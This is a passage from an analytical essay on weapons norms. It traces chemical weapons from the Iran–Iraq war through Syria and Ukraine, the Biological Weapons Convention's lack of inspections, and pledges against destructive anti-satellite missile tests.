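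After 1945, fear of retaliation explains less of the restraint. Price and Tannenwald list wars, including those in Korea, Vietnam and Algeria, in which armies refrained from using gas even though the other side had none. But American troops used tear gas widely in Vietnam, and the French historian Christophe Lafaye has since documented that French units used toxic gas against fighters hiding in Algerian caves. Even so, no army in these wars used gas on anything like the scale of the First World War.

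### From the Iran–Iraq war to inspections

Iraq ended this period of relative restraint. It used mustard gas against Iranian troops from 1983 and nerve agents from 1984, and a 1991 American intelligence estimate put Iranian casualties at more than 50,000. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, killing between 3,000 and 5,000 people. UN investigators had confirmed the use of gas in 1984, but several powerful governments preferred an Iraqi victory to an Iranian one. The Security Council did not name Iraq as responsible until 1986, and it never punished Iraq for the attacks during the war.

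The war showed that gas still had military value against soldiers with poor protection, and that a ban on use could not stop a government from building up a stockpile in peacetime. Governments had been negotiating a ban on possession in Geneva for years. The end of the Cold War made agreement easier, as did the fear that Iraq would use gas against the American-led coalition in 1991, though Iraq did not do so.

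The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in 1997. It prohibits making, storing, transferring or using chemical weapons, and it created an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague. Members can check on one another in several ways:

- **Declarations.** Each member lists its chemical weapons, the factories that made them, and civilian plants that handle certain chemicals.
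- **Routine inspections.** Inspectors watch the destruction of weapons and visit civilian plants to compare their records with what they find.
- **Challenge inspections.** Any member can demand a search of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member had used this power by 2025, partly because an inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser.
- **Investigations of alleged use.** Members can ask for experts to collect samples and interview witnesses after a suspected attack.

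Eight states declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. Russia, which had the largest share, finished destroying its declared stock in 2017, and the United States destroyed the last of its own, and of the world's declared total, in July 2023. The Chemical Weapons Convention is the only treaty to have eliminated an entire declared class of weapons of mass destruction under international inspection. It helped that armies had lost interest in chemical weapons. Before the convention was complete, both superpowers had already agreed to destroy most of their ageing stocks.

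The convention has 193 members. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside it, though Israel has signed. Price and Tannenwald note that Arab governments objected to the convention in the 1990s because Israel could keep its nuclear weapons, and that they did not defend using gas. Price and Tannenwald think this shows the norm growing stronger, because the dispute had moved from whether gas was inhumane to which other weapons belonged in the same category.

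### Syria

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a group of rebel-held Damascus suburbs. Estimates of the deaths range from about 300 to more than 1,400. Price (2013) points out in *The World's Red Line* that the attack moved the United States to threaten force when more than 100,000 earlier deaths in the war had not. Instead of striking, the United States agreed with Russia on a plan under which Syria joined the convention and gave up its declared stock of about 1,300 tonnes.

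Within weeks of the Ghouta attack, Price (2013) argued in *Taboo or Not Taboo* that it had reinforced the taboo, because both sides in the war denied responsibility and most governments reacted with outrage. Later events made this harder to accept. Syrian forces dropped chlorine on rebel-held towns and used sarin again in April 2017. E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* questions whether the norm survived so well, given that the threatened strikes never came, the Security Council couldn't agree on how to assign blame for Ghouta, and few of those responsible seemed likely to face trial. The United States did strike Syrian targets in 2017, and again with Britain and France in 2018, but the government stayed in power for six more years.

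The inspectorate recovered after the chemical attacks in Syria. In June 2018 members gave the OPCW the power to identify the attackers, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), its investigators published their fifth report in January 2026, concluding that there were reasonable grounds to believe that a helicopter of the former government's air force dropped at least one gas cylinder near Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people.

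The fall of Bashar al-Assad's government in December 2024 gave the inspectors access to the country and showed how much they had missed. By March 2026 they had settled only seven of 26 problems with Syria's declarations, and more than 100 sites might still have links to the programme. In January they went to a base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders and found none. Syrian officials told them the cylinders had left the base on 24 December and had reportedly been destroyed in a scrapyard.

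The OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, told members in November 2026 that inspectors had found 42 undeclared aerial bombs in Syria in May. In August they verified the bombs' destruction, the first in Syria since 2014 (Syria's state news agency, in Ibrahim (2026), *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*; Al-Monitor (2026), *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*). Members had restored Syria's vote in July (Euronews (2026), *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*). The work may now slow because the United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons, as Koblentz (2026) reported in October in *Chemical Security Is National Security*.

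### Ukraine

Most of the allegations in Ukraine concern CS, a common tear gas. Police may use it, but the convention forbids it as a method of warfare, partly because soldiers under gas attack cannot tell whether the gas is lethal and may retaliate with something worse. Troops also use it to drive enemies out of trenches into the open, where other weapons kill them.

The OPCW has sent experts to Ukraine three times at Kyiv's request. In November 2024 two laboratories, working separately, found CS in a grenade from a trench and in the soil beside it (OPCW (2024)). The second mission found it in every grenade that Ukraine had collected from an observation post and a resting position (OPCW (2025)). The third found it on the ground where grenades had landed and found traces on the frame of a wrecked drone (OPCW (2025)). None of the missions named a culprit. Arms Control Today's *OPCW Finds More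 Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* explains that their mandate was to establish whether the grenades came from the front line, not who had supplied them. The OPCW's power to assign blame, which its members created in 2018, applies only to Syria.

Ukraine therefore investigated a September 2024 attack itself, with OPCW help. Its report, which reached members in November 2026, is the first to link the use of CS to the Russian military, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026). The investigators relied partly on a pro-Russian Telegram channel's video of a grenade falling on Ukrainian troops. The OPCW judged that Ukraine's handling of the evidence met its standards, but Russia's envoy called the Telegram post a fabrication (Vivdych, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*, 2026). Ukraine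 counts about 14,000 such incidents since 2022, of which 3,000 left soldiers needing medical care.

More seriously, the United States accused Russia in 2024 of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, and imposed sanctions (University of Navarra's *The use of Riot Control Agents*). Dutch and German intelligence agencies made the same accusation in July 2025. Russia denies it and accuses Ukraine of using toxic chemicals. It has asked for an OPCW visit of its own, and the two sides were still discussing the terms in March 2026. In February 2026, five European governments announced that Navalny, who died in prison in 2024, had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. Fernando Arias, then head of the OPCW, confirmed that using any toxic chemical to kill breaks the convention, whether or not it comes from an animal.

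Other states still treat all this as a violation. In November 2026, 35 countries demanded that Russia immediately stop using toxic chemicals and tear gas in Ukraine (Fenbert (2026), *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents as weapons*). The same week, Russia failed for the fourth consecutive time to win a seat on the OPCW's governing council, receiving 46 votes and losing to Poland and Estonia (UNN (2026), *росія вчетверте поспіль не потрапила до Виконавчої ради ОЗХЗ*). But the 35 countries that made the demand are fewer than a fifth of the OPCW's members, and no member has made a request about the alleged chemical attacks in Sudan that is detailed enough for the OPCW to act on.

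### An early rule that survived, or a late success?

The main violations and accusations, side by side, support two different explanations.

| User | Could the target reply in kind? | What the government said |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1915 | Not for the first five months | The declaration did not cover cylinders, and gas was no crueller than shells |
| Italy in Ethiopia, 1935–36 | No | Ethiopia was not a civilised nation |
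| Japan in China, 1937–45 | Hardly | Denied using poison gas |
| Iraq, 1983–88 | Not at first, and barely later | Denied it until 1988, then claimed self-defence while supporting the general rule |
| Syria, from 2013 | No | Denied it |
| Russia in Ukraine, from 2022 (alleged) | Not with lethal gas | Denies it and accuses Ukraine |

The last column is Price's best evidence. Germany defended gas as a legitimate weapon, whereas no later government on the list claimed that it was humane. Price argues that users who hide what they are doing strengthen the idea that it is abnormal (BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement*). But a denial can also be an easy way to avoid sanctions or air strikes. Syria's government issued denials for years while its aircraft kept dropping chlorine. Denials show that a government knows the norm and expects trouble for breaking it, but not that the norm restrains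 it.

The middle column supports fear of retaliation as the explanation for restraint. No government on the list began a lethal gas attack on an enemy that could immediately do the same. But many governments whose enemies could not retaliate did not use gas either, so an enemy's weakness makes violations possible without making them likely. Carnegie Council's *The Rise and Fall and Rise of Chemical Weapons* notes that somebody has used chemical weapons in almost every decade since the First World War. The norm is among the strongest weapons norms in adoption and recovery, but its restraint holds among strong states fighting one another and is much less reliable for everyone else.

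Price argues that the early rule against gas survived being broken. If he is right, governments should ban a weapon early even if they expect the ban to fail, because a broken rule makes the next one easier to agree on. The negotiations of the 1920s support this view. Bombing is a useful comparison, since delegates restricted gas shells and bombs from balloons at the same conference and armies ignored both limits in the same war, but only gas had a new treaty within seven years of the armistice. One difference is that the balloon ban had expired while the gas declaration had no time limit, so diplomats in the 1920s could treat gas as already illegal. Another is that air forces were growing and their commanders expected bombers to win the next war, while few generals expected gas to do so.

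On the other reading, the norm was a late success, and the 1899 declaration was little more than a convenient precedent for diplomats. The restraint that mattered came after 1918, when armies knew how gas worked, owned masks and expected retaliation. Inspections, the most effective part of the regime, came in 1993, after 78 years of intermittent use. This reading implies that governments that miss the chance to set a norm early can still succeed later, but only once armies have learned that they can win without the weapon, and people are harmed in the meantime.

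The evidence favours the late reading for restraint and Price's for the speed of the recovery. The 1899 declaration did not protect the soldiers at Ypres, but it probably helped diplomats agree on a ban in 1925 rather than years later or not at all. Because that effect depended on a shock that few people in 1899 foresaw and on a lobbying campaign that went wrong, the case shows only that a failed early rule can be useful.

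## Biological weapons: a ban before wide use, without inspection

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned germ warfare along with gas. German agents had infected horses and mules behind enemy lines during the First World War, but no army had used germs on a battlefield. By 1972, when states agreed to give up biological weapons altogether, several had built and stored them, but only Japan had used them on a large scale. Whether the 1972 convention came early or late therefore depends on whether timing is measured by when states acquired the weapons or by how much they had used them in war. Unlike the chemical weapons convention of 1993, it has no inspectors.

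### A weapon that worked, and that Washington gave up

Japan's programme began in 1932 under an army doctor, Shiro Ishii. His Unit 731, in occupied Manchuria, tested diseases on prisoners and Chinese villagers, and in 1940 Japanese aircraft dropped plague-infected fleas on Chinese towns, causing outbreaks. After the war American intelligence gave Ishii immunity from prosecution in return for his data. The Soviet Union tried twelve Japanese servicemen in 1949, but Western governments dismissed the trial as propaganda.

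Britain, Canada and the United States had begun their own programmes partly because they feared a German one, which never produced a practical weapon. The American work continued for more than two decades after Germany's defeat, as the arms control specialist Jonathan Tucker describes in *Biological warfare*, his Issues in Science and Technology review of Ed Regis's history *The Biology of Doom*. In 1964 the United States held 20 night-time trials in the Pacific, in which a bomber released bacteria upwind of caged monkeys on tugboats. The largest cloud travelled more than 60 miles before it stopped being infectious, so an attack on a whole city was feasible. By the late 1960s the army had seven agents ready in bomblets and spray tanks.

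On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, and in February 1970 he added toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce. He said the weapons had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". Tucker thinks this was false, because trials had shown that the agents behaved fairly predictably and none of those in the arsenal spread from person to person. He finds two other motives more plausible. American planners feared that poor countries would adopt germs as a cheap answer to nuclear weapons, and by renouncing them the United States misleadingly signaled that they weren't worth the effort. Nixon was also being criticized for using herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam, and giving up germs might quiet the critics and let him keep the chemical arsenal, which the Pentagon valued more.

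Regis also points to an accident in Utah in 1968, when nerve gas from an army test killed 3,000 sheep. Tucker objects that nerve gas is a chemical weapon, but the accident drew Congress's attention to both the chemical and biological arsenals.

A six-month government review had concluded that biological weapons gave the United States no compelling military advantage. This finding is compatible with Tucker's evidence that the weapons worked. Germs take days to make people ill, so they can't stop an advancing army, and the United States already had nuclear weapons for destroying cities. According to his speechwriter William Safire, Nixon said he would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

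### What the convention bans

In 1968 Britain proposed negotiating on biological weapons separately from chemical ones, which armies were less willing to give up. The Soviet Union insisted on treating both together until 1971. The talks then moved fast, and the convention opened for signature in April 1972, less than two and a half years after Nixon's speech.

Members promise never to make, obtain or keep germs or toxins unless a peaceful purpose, such as protection against disease, justifies both the type and the amount. Lawyers call this a general-purpose criterion because whether a germ or toxin is allowed depends on what it is for. A laboratory may keep a small amount of anthrax to test a vaccine, but no peaceful purpose would justify a tonne. The wording is general in Canfil's sense, so it covers engineered organisms that negotiators couldn't have listed in 1972. Members also renounce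 weapons and equipment designed to deliver germs or toxins. The article doesn't mention use, which the 1925 protocol had already banned, but members agreed in 1996 that the convention effectively prohibits it too.

The drawback is that outsiders can't see what a biological programme is for. Vats that grow vaccine can also grow a weapon, and according to Vaynman and Volpe's theory, a technology like that needs intrusive inspection. Research on defences is just as ambiguous. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, work that American officials called defensive.

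The convention doesn't provide for inspections. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto. Russia is the only member to have complained to the Council. In 2022 it accused the United States of military biological work in Ukraine, and only China joined it in voting for an investigation. Members also began exchanging annual reports on their laboratories and disease outbreaks in 1987, but many don't send them.

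### The programme that grew after the signature

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928 and expanded the work after signing the convention. In the early 1970s its leaders set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that posed as a civilian drug enterprise. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, told the US Congress in 1998 that more than 60,000 people had worked on the weapons and that the country had stored hundreds of tonnes of anthrax. These figures come from one defector, and some historians think the Soviet Union relied less on stockpiles than on factories that could start production if war came. The programme is still generally considered the largest of its kind in history.

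Alibek also recalled that he and his colleagues hadn't believed Nixon and had assumed the Americans were hiding their programme better. The United States had destroyed its stocks, but without inspections it had no way to prove it.

The first public sign of the Soviet programme was an accident in April 1979, when at least 66 people died of anthrax in the city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory, while the Soviet government blamed tainted meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had urged Nixon's government to give up the weapons, found the Soviet explanation plausible for years. In 1992 he took a team to the city, and they found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

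By then two senior scientists had defected, Vladimir Pasechnik to Britain in 1989 and Alibek to the United States in 1992. That year President Yeltsin admitted the programme and banned it. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites, but Russia never opened its military laboratories and the visits stopped in the mid-1990s. The United States still assesses that Russia has an offensive programme, which Russia denies. Other governments therefore learned about the programme from a leak, two defectors and a change of regime, with almost no help from the convention's own procedures.

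### Trying to add inspections

A special conference in 1994 set up a group to negotiate a protocol that would strengthen the convention. Drafts by the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997) would have had members send declarations to a new organisation, and later drafts added visits and investigations. The talks ended after the United States rejected the text in July 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose American defence research and company secrets.

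Iraq's case supports both sides. After the 1991 war, UN inspectors had powers there that no protocol would have given them, yet Iraq denied making biological weapons until 1995. It admitted production only after the inspectors had traced imports of far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use. Inspectors can uncover a hidden programme, but routine visits to declared sites would probably have missed this one.

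Members did not return to verification for 21 years. In 2022 they created a working group on seven subjects, including compliance and verification, and gave it 60 days of meetings over four years. According to the BWC *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), that decision left the 1994 group's mandate intact, so the abandoned protocol talks could still legally resume. The new group, which decides by consensus, failed to finish its work in December 2025, and Russia blocked the agenda of the members' annual meeting the following week.

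Progress in 2026 was faster on paper. CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) reports that the agreed share of the draft rose from about 60% to 75% during February's session, though members remained split over whether all verification measures must be legally binding. By the end of August the share was 93.5%, counting text that delegates had accepted only informally. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Iran and Russia as the two main objectors and records that the United States also questioned the words "legally-binding". NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that the older dispute over export controls also remained unresolved, since some members want easier access to biological technology and others insist on their right to withhold it.

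The talks are further from inspections than the percentages suggest. The draft would set up two new mechanisms, one to review scientific developments and one to support international cooperation. On verification, it would mainly create another working group to discuss the subject. According to a United Nations transcript, delegates agreed on 21 August that the group's topics should follow the categories in the convention's first article: prohibited activities, agents and their quantities, and equipment. Even if members accept the whole report, they will still have to design any inspections and agree to them.

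The last session opened on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told delegates that the convention still had no way to verify compliance and that AI was making the weapons easier to obtain, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, had warned in August that the process could collapse without an agreement. Some delegates were already asking privately whether a different forum might work better. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, thought the 1925 protocol was an obvious choice.

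### Could AI do the checking?

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system" (quoted in Fluegel 2025). The proposal surprised diplomats because the United States had resisted verification for more than two decades.

No plan followed the speech. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, by the disarmament researcher Jean Pascal Zanders, describes an event in Geneva that December where American officials were supposed to explain the idea. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, said AI could help governments fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research, watch supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification only in his last paragraph and didn't connect it to AI. The officials sidestepped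 questions about how anyone would test such a system or keep confidence in it.

The uses on DiNanno's list could still help. Software that compares published papers, trade records and annual reports might detect the kind of mismatch that exposed Iraq, and much faster. But it can only analyse data that somebody has collected, and a government running a secret programme would hide the revealing data. Inspectors could use AI to decide where to look, but they would still need the right to enter. An accused government would also have to accept the software's results, and Russia already disputes the findings of human inspectors on chemical weapons.

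### Two norms with different records

The 1925 protocol and the 1972 convention support two norms, one against using biological weapons and one against having them, and their records differ.

| Test | Using biological weapons | Developing or holding them |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Governments accused of use deny it, and none defends it | 189 members, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* |
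| Restraint | No state has openly used them in war since 1945 | The Soviet Union broke the ban for about twenty years. South Africa, also a member, ran a much smaller secret programme in the 1980s |
| Recovery | Hard to judge without a proven large breach | Russia admitted the breach in 1992 but never opened its military sites, and it paid no lasting price |

The record on use is probably as good as it looks, but nobody can be certain because, as Tucker points out, an army could start an epidemic that doctors took for a natural one. False accusations are a problem too. North Korea and China accused the United States of germ warfare in the Korean War, and Soviet documents later suggested that the evidence had been fabricated. In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of spraying fungal toxins in Southeast Asia, but many scientists came to believe that the yellow spots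 cited as evidence were bee droppings. A standing inspectorate could have investigated such claims at the time.

The convention only partly succeeded in preventing possession. Tucker rejects Regis's verdict that Nixon was naive, arguing that many more states would probably have sought the weapons if the United States had kept its own. Scharre and Lamberth similarly count the ban among the more successful agreements despite its violators. But one of the convention's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official copies, had the largest programme in the world. In the earlier tally, counting the ban as a partial success would cut the share of early-use rules that held from 64% to 55%.

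### Why states signed, and why one cheated

The signing of the Biological Weapons Convention supports the case for early rules. But the theory of entrenchment behind that case predicts that a weapon with 25 years of budgets, factories and trained staff will be hard to abandon, yet Nixon gave up American biological weapons by announcing it in a speech. The most likely reason is that no American commander had ever fought with them or built a war plan that depended on them. If so, using a weapon in combat entrenches it more than fielding it does, and a government may still be able to act after it has built a stockpile.

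Visible harm explains the ban on biological weapons less well than it explains the ban on landmines. Few people outside China knew about Japan's victims, and the American bargain with Ishii helped keep it that way. The protests of the late 1960s were mostly about chemicals. Tucker puts more weight on an old and widespread revulsion against poison and disease. That would help explain why governments avoid using germ weapons openly, though it evidently didn't stop them from making such weapons in secret.

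Whether states gave up only what they didn't value is harder to settle. The American decision fits that view well, since the United States had nuclear weapons and thought it could do without biological ones. But the Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons, and in the same years it chose to expand its biological program in secret, with enormous effort. The properties of the weapon can't explain that difference. The two governments judged its value differently, each without knowing what the other was doing.

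Inspections might have reduced that ignorance, but insisting on them could have prevented a treaty. Negotiators on chemical weapons held out for inspections and waited another 21 years for a treaty, during which Iraq gassed Iranian soldiers and Kurdish civilians. For biological weapons, states accepted an early treaty and planned to strengthen it later, much as Percy and Renic recommend. The United States had already renounced the weapons, so signing required almost nothing more of it and it had little reason to bargain hard over inspections. Governments have been trying to add inspections since the 1990s, but the members that object already have the treaty they wanted.

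## Anti-satellite tests: restraint declared by states that already have the weapon

An anti-satellite missile test is much harder to hide than the Soviet germ programme was, because anyone with a good radar can count the pieces of debris. Western governments needed defectors and a change of regime to confirm the germ programme. When the United States declared its moratorium on destructive tests in April 2022, it asked other states to join but did not offer to give up the missiles. By then, four states had shown they could destroy a satellite, though none had done so in war.

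### How a missile test pollutes an orbit

A direct-ascent anti-satellite missile climbs from the ground, a ship or an aircraft to its target without going into orbit. Near the top of its climb, it releases a small guided vehicle that steers into the satellite's path. The vehicle needs no explosive because a satellite in low orbit moves at about 7.5 kilometres a second, and a collision at that speed shatters both objects.

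The collision throws the fragments into slightly different orbits, so over the following months they spread from a cloud into a shell around the Earth that other satellites have to pass through. A fragment one centimetre across can cripple a satellite, and more than 1.2 million pieces of debris larger than that are already in orbit, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (2026). Only drag from the upper atmosphere removes them. This happens within months for most fragments at 250 kilometres, but takes years at 500 kilometres and can take decades or centuries above 800 kilometres. The debris endangers every country's satellites, including those of the country that ran the test.

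The United States destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile in 1985. No state did so again for 21 years, and then four did in turn. The counts below cover debris that radar can track, generally pieces at least ten centimetres across.

| Test | Target and height | Tracked pieces | What became of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, January 2007 | Old weather satellite, about 860 km | About 3,500 | Most are still in orbit |
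| United States, February 2008 | Failed spy satellite, about 250 km | About 175 | All fell back by the end of 2009 |
| India, March 2019 | Satellite launched as a target, about 280 km | About 130 | All fell back by mid-2022 |
| Russia, November 2021 | Dead Soviet satellite, about 480 km | More than 1,500 on the first day, about 1,800 in all | Most have fallen back |

China said nothing about its test for twelve days. The United States announced its test beforehand and said it wanted to stop a tank of toxic fuel from reaching the ground, though many foreign observers thought it was responding to China's test. India said it had chosen a low orbit so that the debris would fall quickly, but the impact threw some pieces higher than the International Space Station. Russia insisted that its test endangered nobody, but seven people on the station, two of them Russian, had to shelter in their capsules.

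Three of the four governments therefore felt they had to offer reassurance about the debris or the danger. Finnemore and Sikkink would take that as a sign of an emerging norm, though it did not stop any of the tests.

### A pledge and a vote

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American pledge five months after the Russian test. Canada joined in May 2022, and 37 states had made the pledge by October 2023, according to *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests* (2023), a study by the Secure World Foundation, an American space security organisation. A later briefing by the foundation, *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*, lists 37 countries besides the United States, or 38 in all, only one more than in October 2023.

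In December 2022 the UN General Assembly passed a non-binding resolution calling on all states to make the same commitment. The vote was 155 to 9, with China and Russia against and India among nine that abstained (SpaceNews, 2023).

About four-fifths of the UN's 193 members voted for the norm, but only a fifth have promised to follow it, which is below the third that Finnemore and Sikkink associate with a tipping point. Most of the states that promised had no anti-satellite missile to test. The four states that have destroyed satellites are among those that matter most to the norm, and only one of them, the United States, has made the pledge.

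### Why states renounced only a kind of test

A missile that can shoot down a long-range missile can usually shoot down a satellite as well, because the rocket, the guidance and the vehicle that strikes the target are much the same. A missile's maximum height is about half its maximum range, if we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth. The Federation of American Scientists gives the example of an interceptor with a range of 2,000 kilometres, which could reach a height of about 1,000 kilometres, above the satellite China destroyed in its 2007 test.

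Satellites are also easier to hit than ballistic missiles. They follow predictable paths and carry few decoys, and the attacker can choose the moment. In 2008 the American navy used a missile-defence interceptor with modified software to destroy a satellite. A ban on such weapons would therefore have restricted missile defence, which the United States would not accept.

Weapons in orbit are just as hard to define, because a satellite that can grab and repair another can also disable it. American diplomats used to argue about which objects counted as weapons, and they were often on the defensive in UN votes. According to the Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral*, the United States and its allies then began to ask which behaviour was responsible instead. Blowing up a satellite with a missile was the easiest behaviour to single out, and the Lowy Institute's October 2026 commentary *Golden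 Dome* argues that such a test hardly needs defining.

The pledge is narrow. A state that has made it may still build and store the missiles, fire one past a satellite, and practise by intercepting a ballistic missile, whose fragments soon fall to Earth. It may also attack a satellite with another satellite, or shoot down an enemy's satellite in a war, because the pledge covers only testing.

Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) covers 13 countries and sorts their weapons into five kinds: direct-ascent missiles, satellites that attack other satellites, electronic jamming and deception, lasers and similar beams, and cyber attacks. Armies have used only the non-destructive kinds in current wars. The pledge against anti-satellite tests therefore covers a weapon that nobody has used in battle, and not the methods that armies use routinely. At UN talks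 in July 2026, some delegates wanted to turn the pledge into a binding ban, while others objected that it was too narrow because it did not cover developing, deploying or using weapons.

### A shared harm, or a cheap promise?

On the more hopeful reading, visible harm made this late norm possible. Most weapons have to be used in war before outsiders can see what they do, but an anti-satellite missile does its damage in the test, so governments had evidence in peacetime, including radar counts of the debris. The harm also fell on powerful people. The Pentagon strongly supported the pledge because debris obstructs America's own use of space. *26 aerospace companies sign statement against destructive anti-satellite tests* (2023) reported support from firms such as Planet, which photographs the Earth with hundreds of satellites. Verification problems stopped or weakened many other weapons rules,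 but checking compliance with this one takes almost no extra effort.

The nearest precedent is the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Like anti-satellite tests, those tests spread pollution across borders, and like the anti-satellite pledges, the treaty banned one kind of test but not the weapon. The United States and the Soviet Union went on testing underground. France and China refused to join and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. Both stopped without having signed, which suggests that holdouts can come to follow a norm of this sort, though it took them more than a decade.

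On the other reading, the United States gave up little by proposing the pledge. In SatNews' *Secure World Foundation Applauds U.S. Government Policy Regarding ASAT Testing* (2022), the foundation described the pledge as formalizing what had been implicit American policy since 2008. The United States had already shown that its missile worked, and missile-defence tests would keep its crews in practice. A country that had never hit a satellite would be giving up much more. Before 2019, some Indian strategists had argued that India should test before a ban could shut it out, as the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had done. If that argument influenced the government, the prospect of a ban helped cause India's 2019 test.

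The second reading explains the American decision well but is harder to reconcile with the Chinese one. China last destroyed a satellite in 2007, a year before the United States did. It has since tested missiles that American officials consider anti-satellite weapons, without hitting a satellite. China would give up about as little as the United States did by making the pledge, but voted against it.

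A better explanation is that the two sides are bargaining over which weapons to limit. China and Russia want a treaty against placing weapons in orbit, and in May 2025 they pointed to Golden Dome, the American plan for missile interceptors on satellites, as the threat such a treaty would stop. The United States calls bans on technologies unworkable and prefers rules on behaviour. The Lowy Institute commentary concludes that each side offers binding rules only where it gives up little that it values. On this account, knowing what a state would give up under a rule helps more in predicting whether it will propose the rule than whether it will join. China could accept the pledge's limits but has reason to withhold its support until Washington accepts limits on interceptors in orbit.

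Both explanations are needed. Governments chose to renounce destructive tests rather than jamming or hostile satellites because debris from the tests endangers every country's satellites, while the other two leave little or no debris. The United States gave up little by stopping, which explains why it went first and why it did so 14 years after its last test.

### Weapons in orbit, 2026

States kept to this restraint while others weakened. On 14 September 2026 Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said the United States had "on-orbit space control weapons", the first time it had acknowledged any. He did not say what they do. Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026) explains that the 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids nuclear weapons in orbit but does not categorically ban other weapons there.

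In late October a Chinese satellite called Shiyan-33 fired a projectile. Sources told Reuters that the test left no dangerous field of debris (The Straits Times, *China tested new space weapon in orbit in October, sources say*, 2026). A second Reuters story added that the target was a missile launched from Earth, but Reuters could not establish whether the projectile hit it (The Straits Times, *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say*, 2026). The New York Times described an interception (quoted in Political Wire, *China Tested a Space-Based Weapon*, 2026). Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, confirmed on 5 December that China had used a weapon from space, but his remarks left it unclear whether the ground-launched missile was a target or a cover for the test (Altman, *New Details On China’s Orbital Missile Interceptor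 Test*, 2026). China's embassy in Washington said it was unaware of any test and that China opposes putting weapons in space.

The test involved the kind of weapon that China's proposed treaty would ban. It did not breach the norm against destructive missile tests, because the projectile came from orbit and nobody has reported that it hit a satellite. President Trump responded that the United States tests weapons in space too. At the same event as Paparo, Meink said the United States had held back for years to discourage others, but that this had become "irresponsible" as China kept testing. He was treating restraint as a bargain that China had broken, and a government that thinks this way about weapons in orbit could come to think the same way about its missile pledge.

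Russia has made its own launches harder to interpret. In a UN filing dated 28 August 2026, it said it would no longer report satellites operated by its defence ministry, although a convention adopted in 1974 requires members to register what they launch. Militarnyi's *Russia Ends 60-Year Practice of Reporting Military Satellites to UN* (2026) traces the change to a Russian law that took effect in January 2026. The first satellite Russia left out was Kosmos-2600, launched that February. Other countries can still track these satellites, but Russia will no longer tell them what they are for. Lapointe's *Russia Will No Longer Report Military Satellite Launches to the UN* (2026) points out that nobody can compel Russia to report.

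In October the United States also accused Russia of using a military satellite to threaten a commercial one that supplies images to Ukraine, and called the approach "deliberately reckless" (Eckel, *US Accuses Russia Of 'Deliberately Reckless' Move With Military Satellite Flyby*). In late November German media reported that NATO intelligence agencies expected Russia to launch a satellite carrying a nuclear weapon before the end of the year. Russia has not commented. Such a launch would break the Outer Space Treaty, one of the early rules that have held longest. Lapointe cites a simulation in which a nuclear explosion in orbit disabled about 98% of satellites within a week.

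The American pledge still stands, but it is not law, so any president can drop it. Two resolutions supporting the UN vote lapsed in Congress, and the Lowy Institute commentary found no later bill that would make the promise binding. In July 2026 American diplomats listed seven proposals for responsible behaviour in space and left the pledge out. Congress did bar tests against objects in space in 1985, for as long as the Soviet Union also refrained, and the next year President Reagan threatened to veto a bill that kept the bar in place.

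### What five quiet years can show

Nobody has reported a destructive test since Russia's in November 2021, just over five years ago, and such a test would be very hard to conceal.

Chance could easily produce a gap that long. States carried out four destructive missile tests in the 15 years from 2007 to 2021, or about 0.27 a year. If tests continued at random at that rate, the probability of none in five years would be *e*^(−0.27 × 5), or about 26%. Counting from 1985 gives five tests in 37 years and a probability of about 51%. Even at the faster rate, the gap would have to last until early 2033 before the probability of its happening by chance fell below 5%. Governments don't test at random, and they react to one another, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they show that the gap so far is weak evidence that a norm has taken hold.

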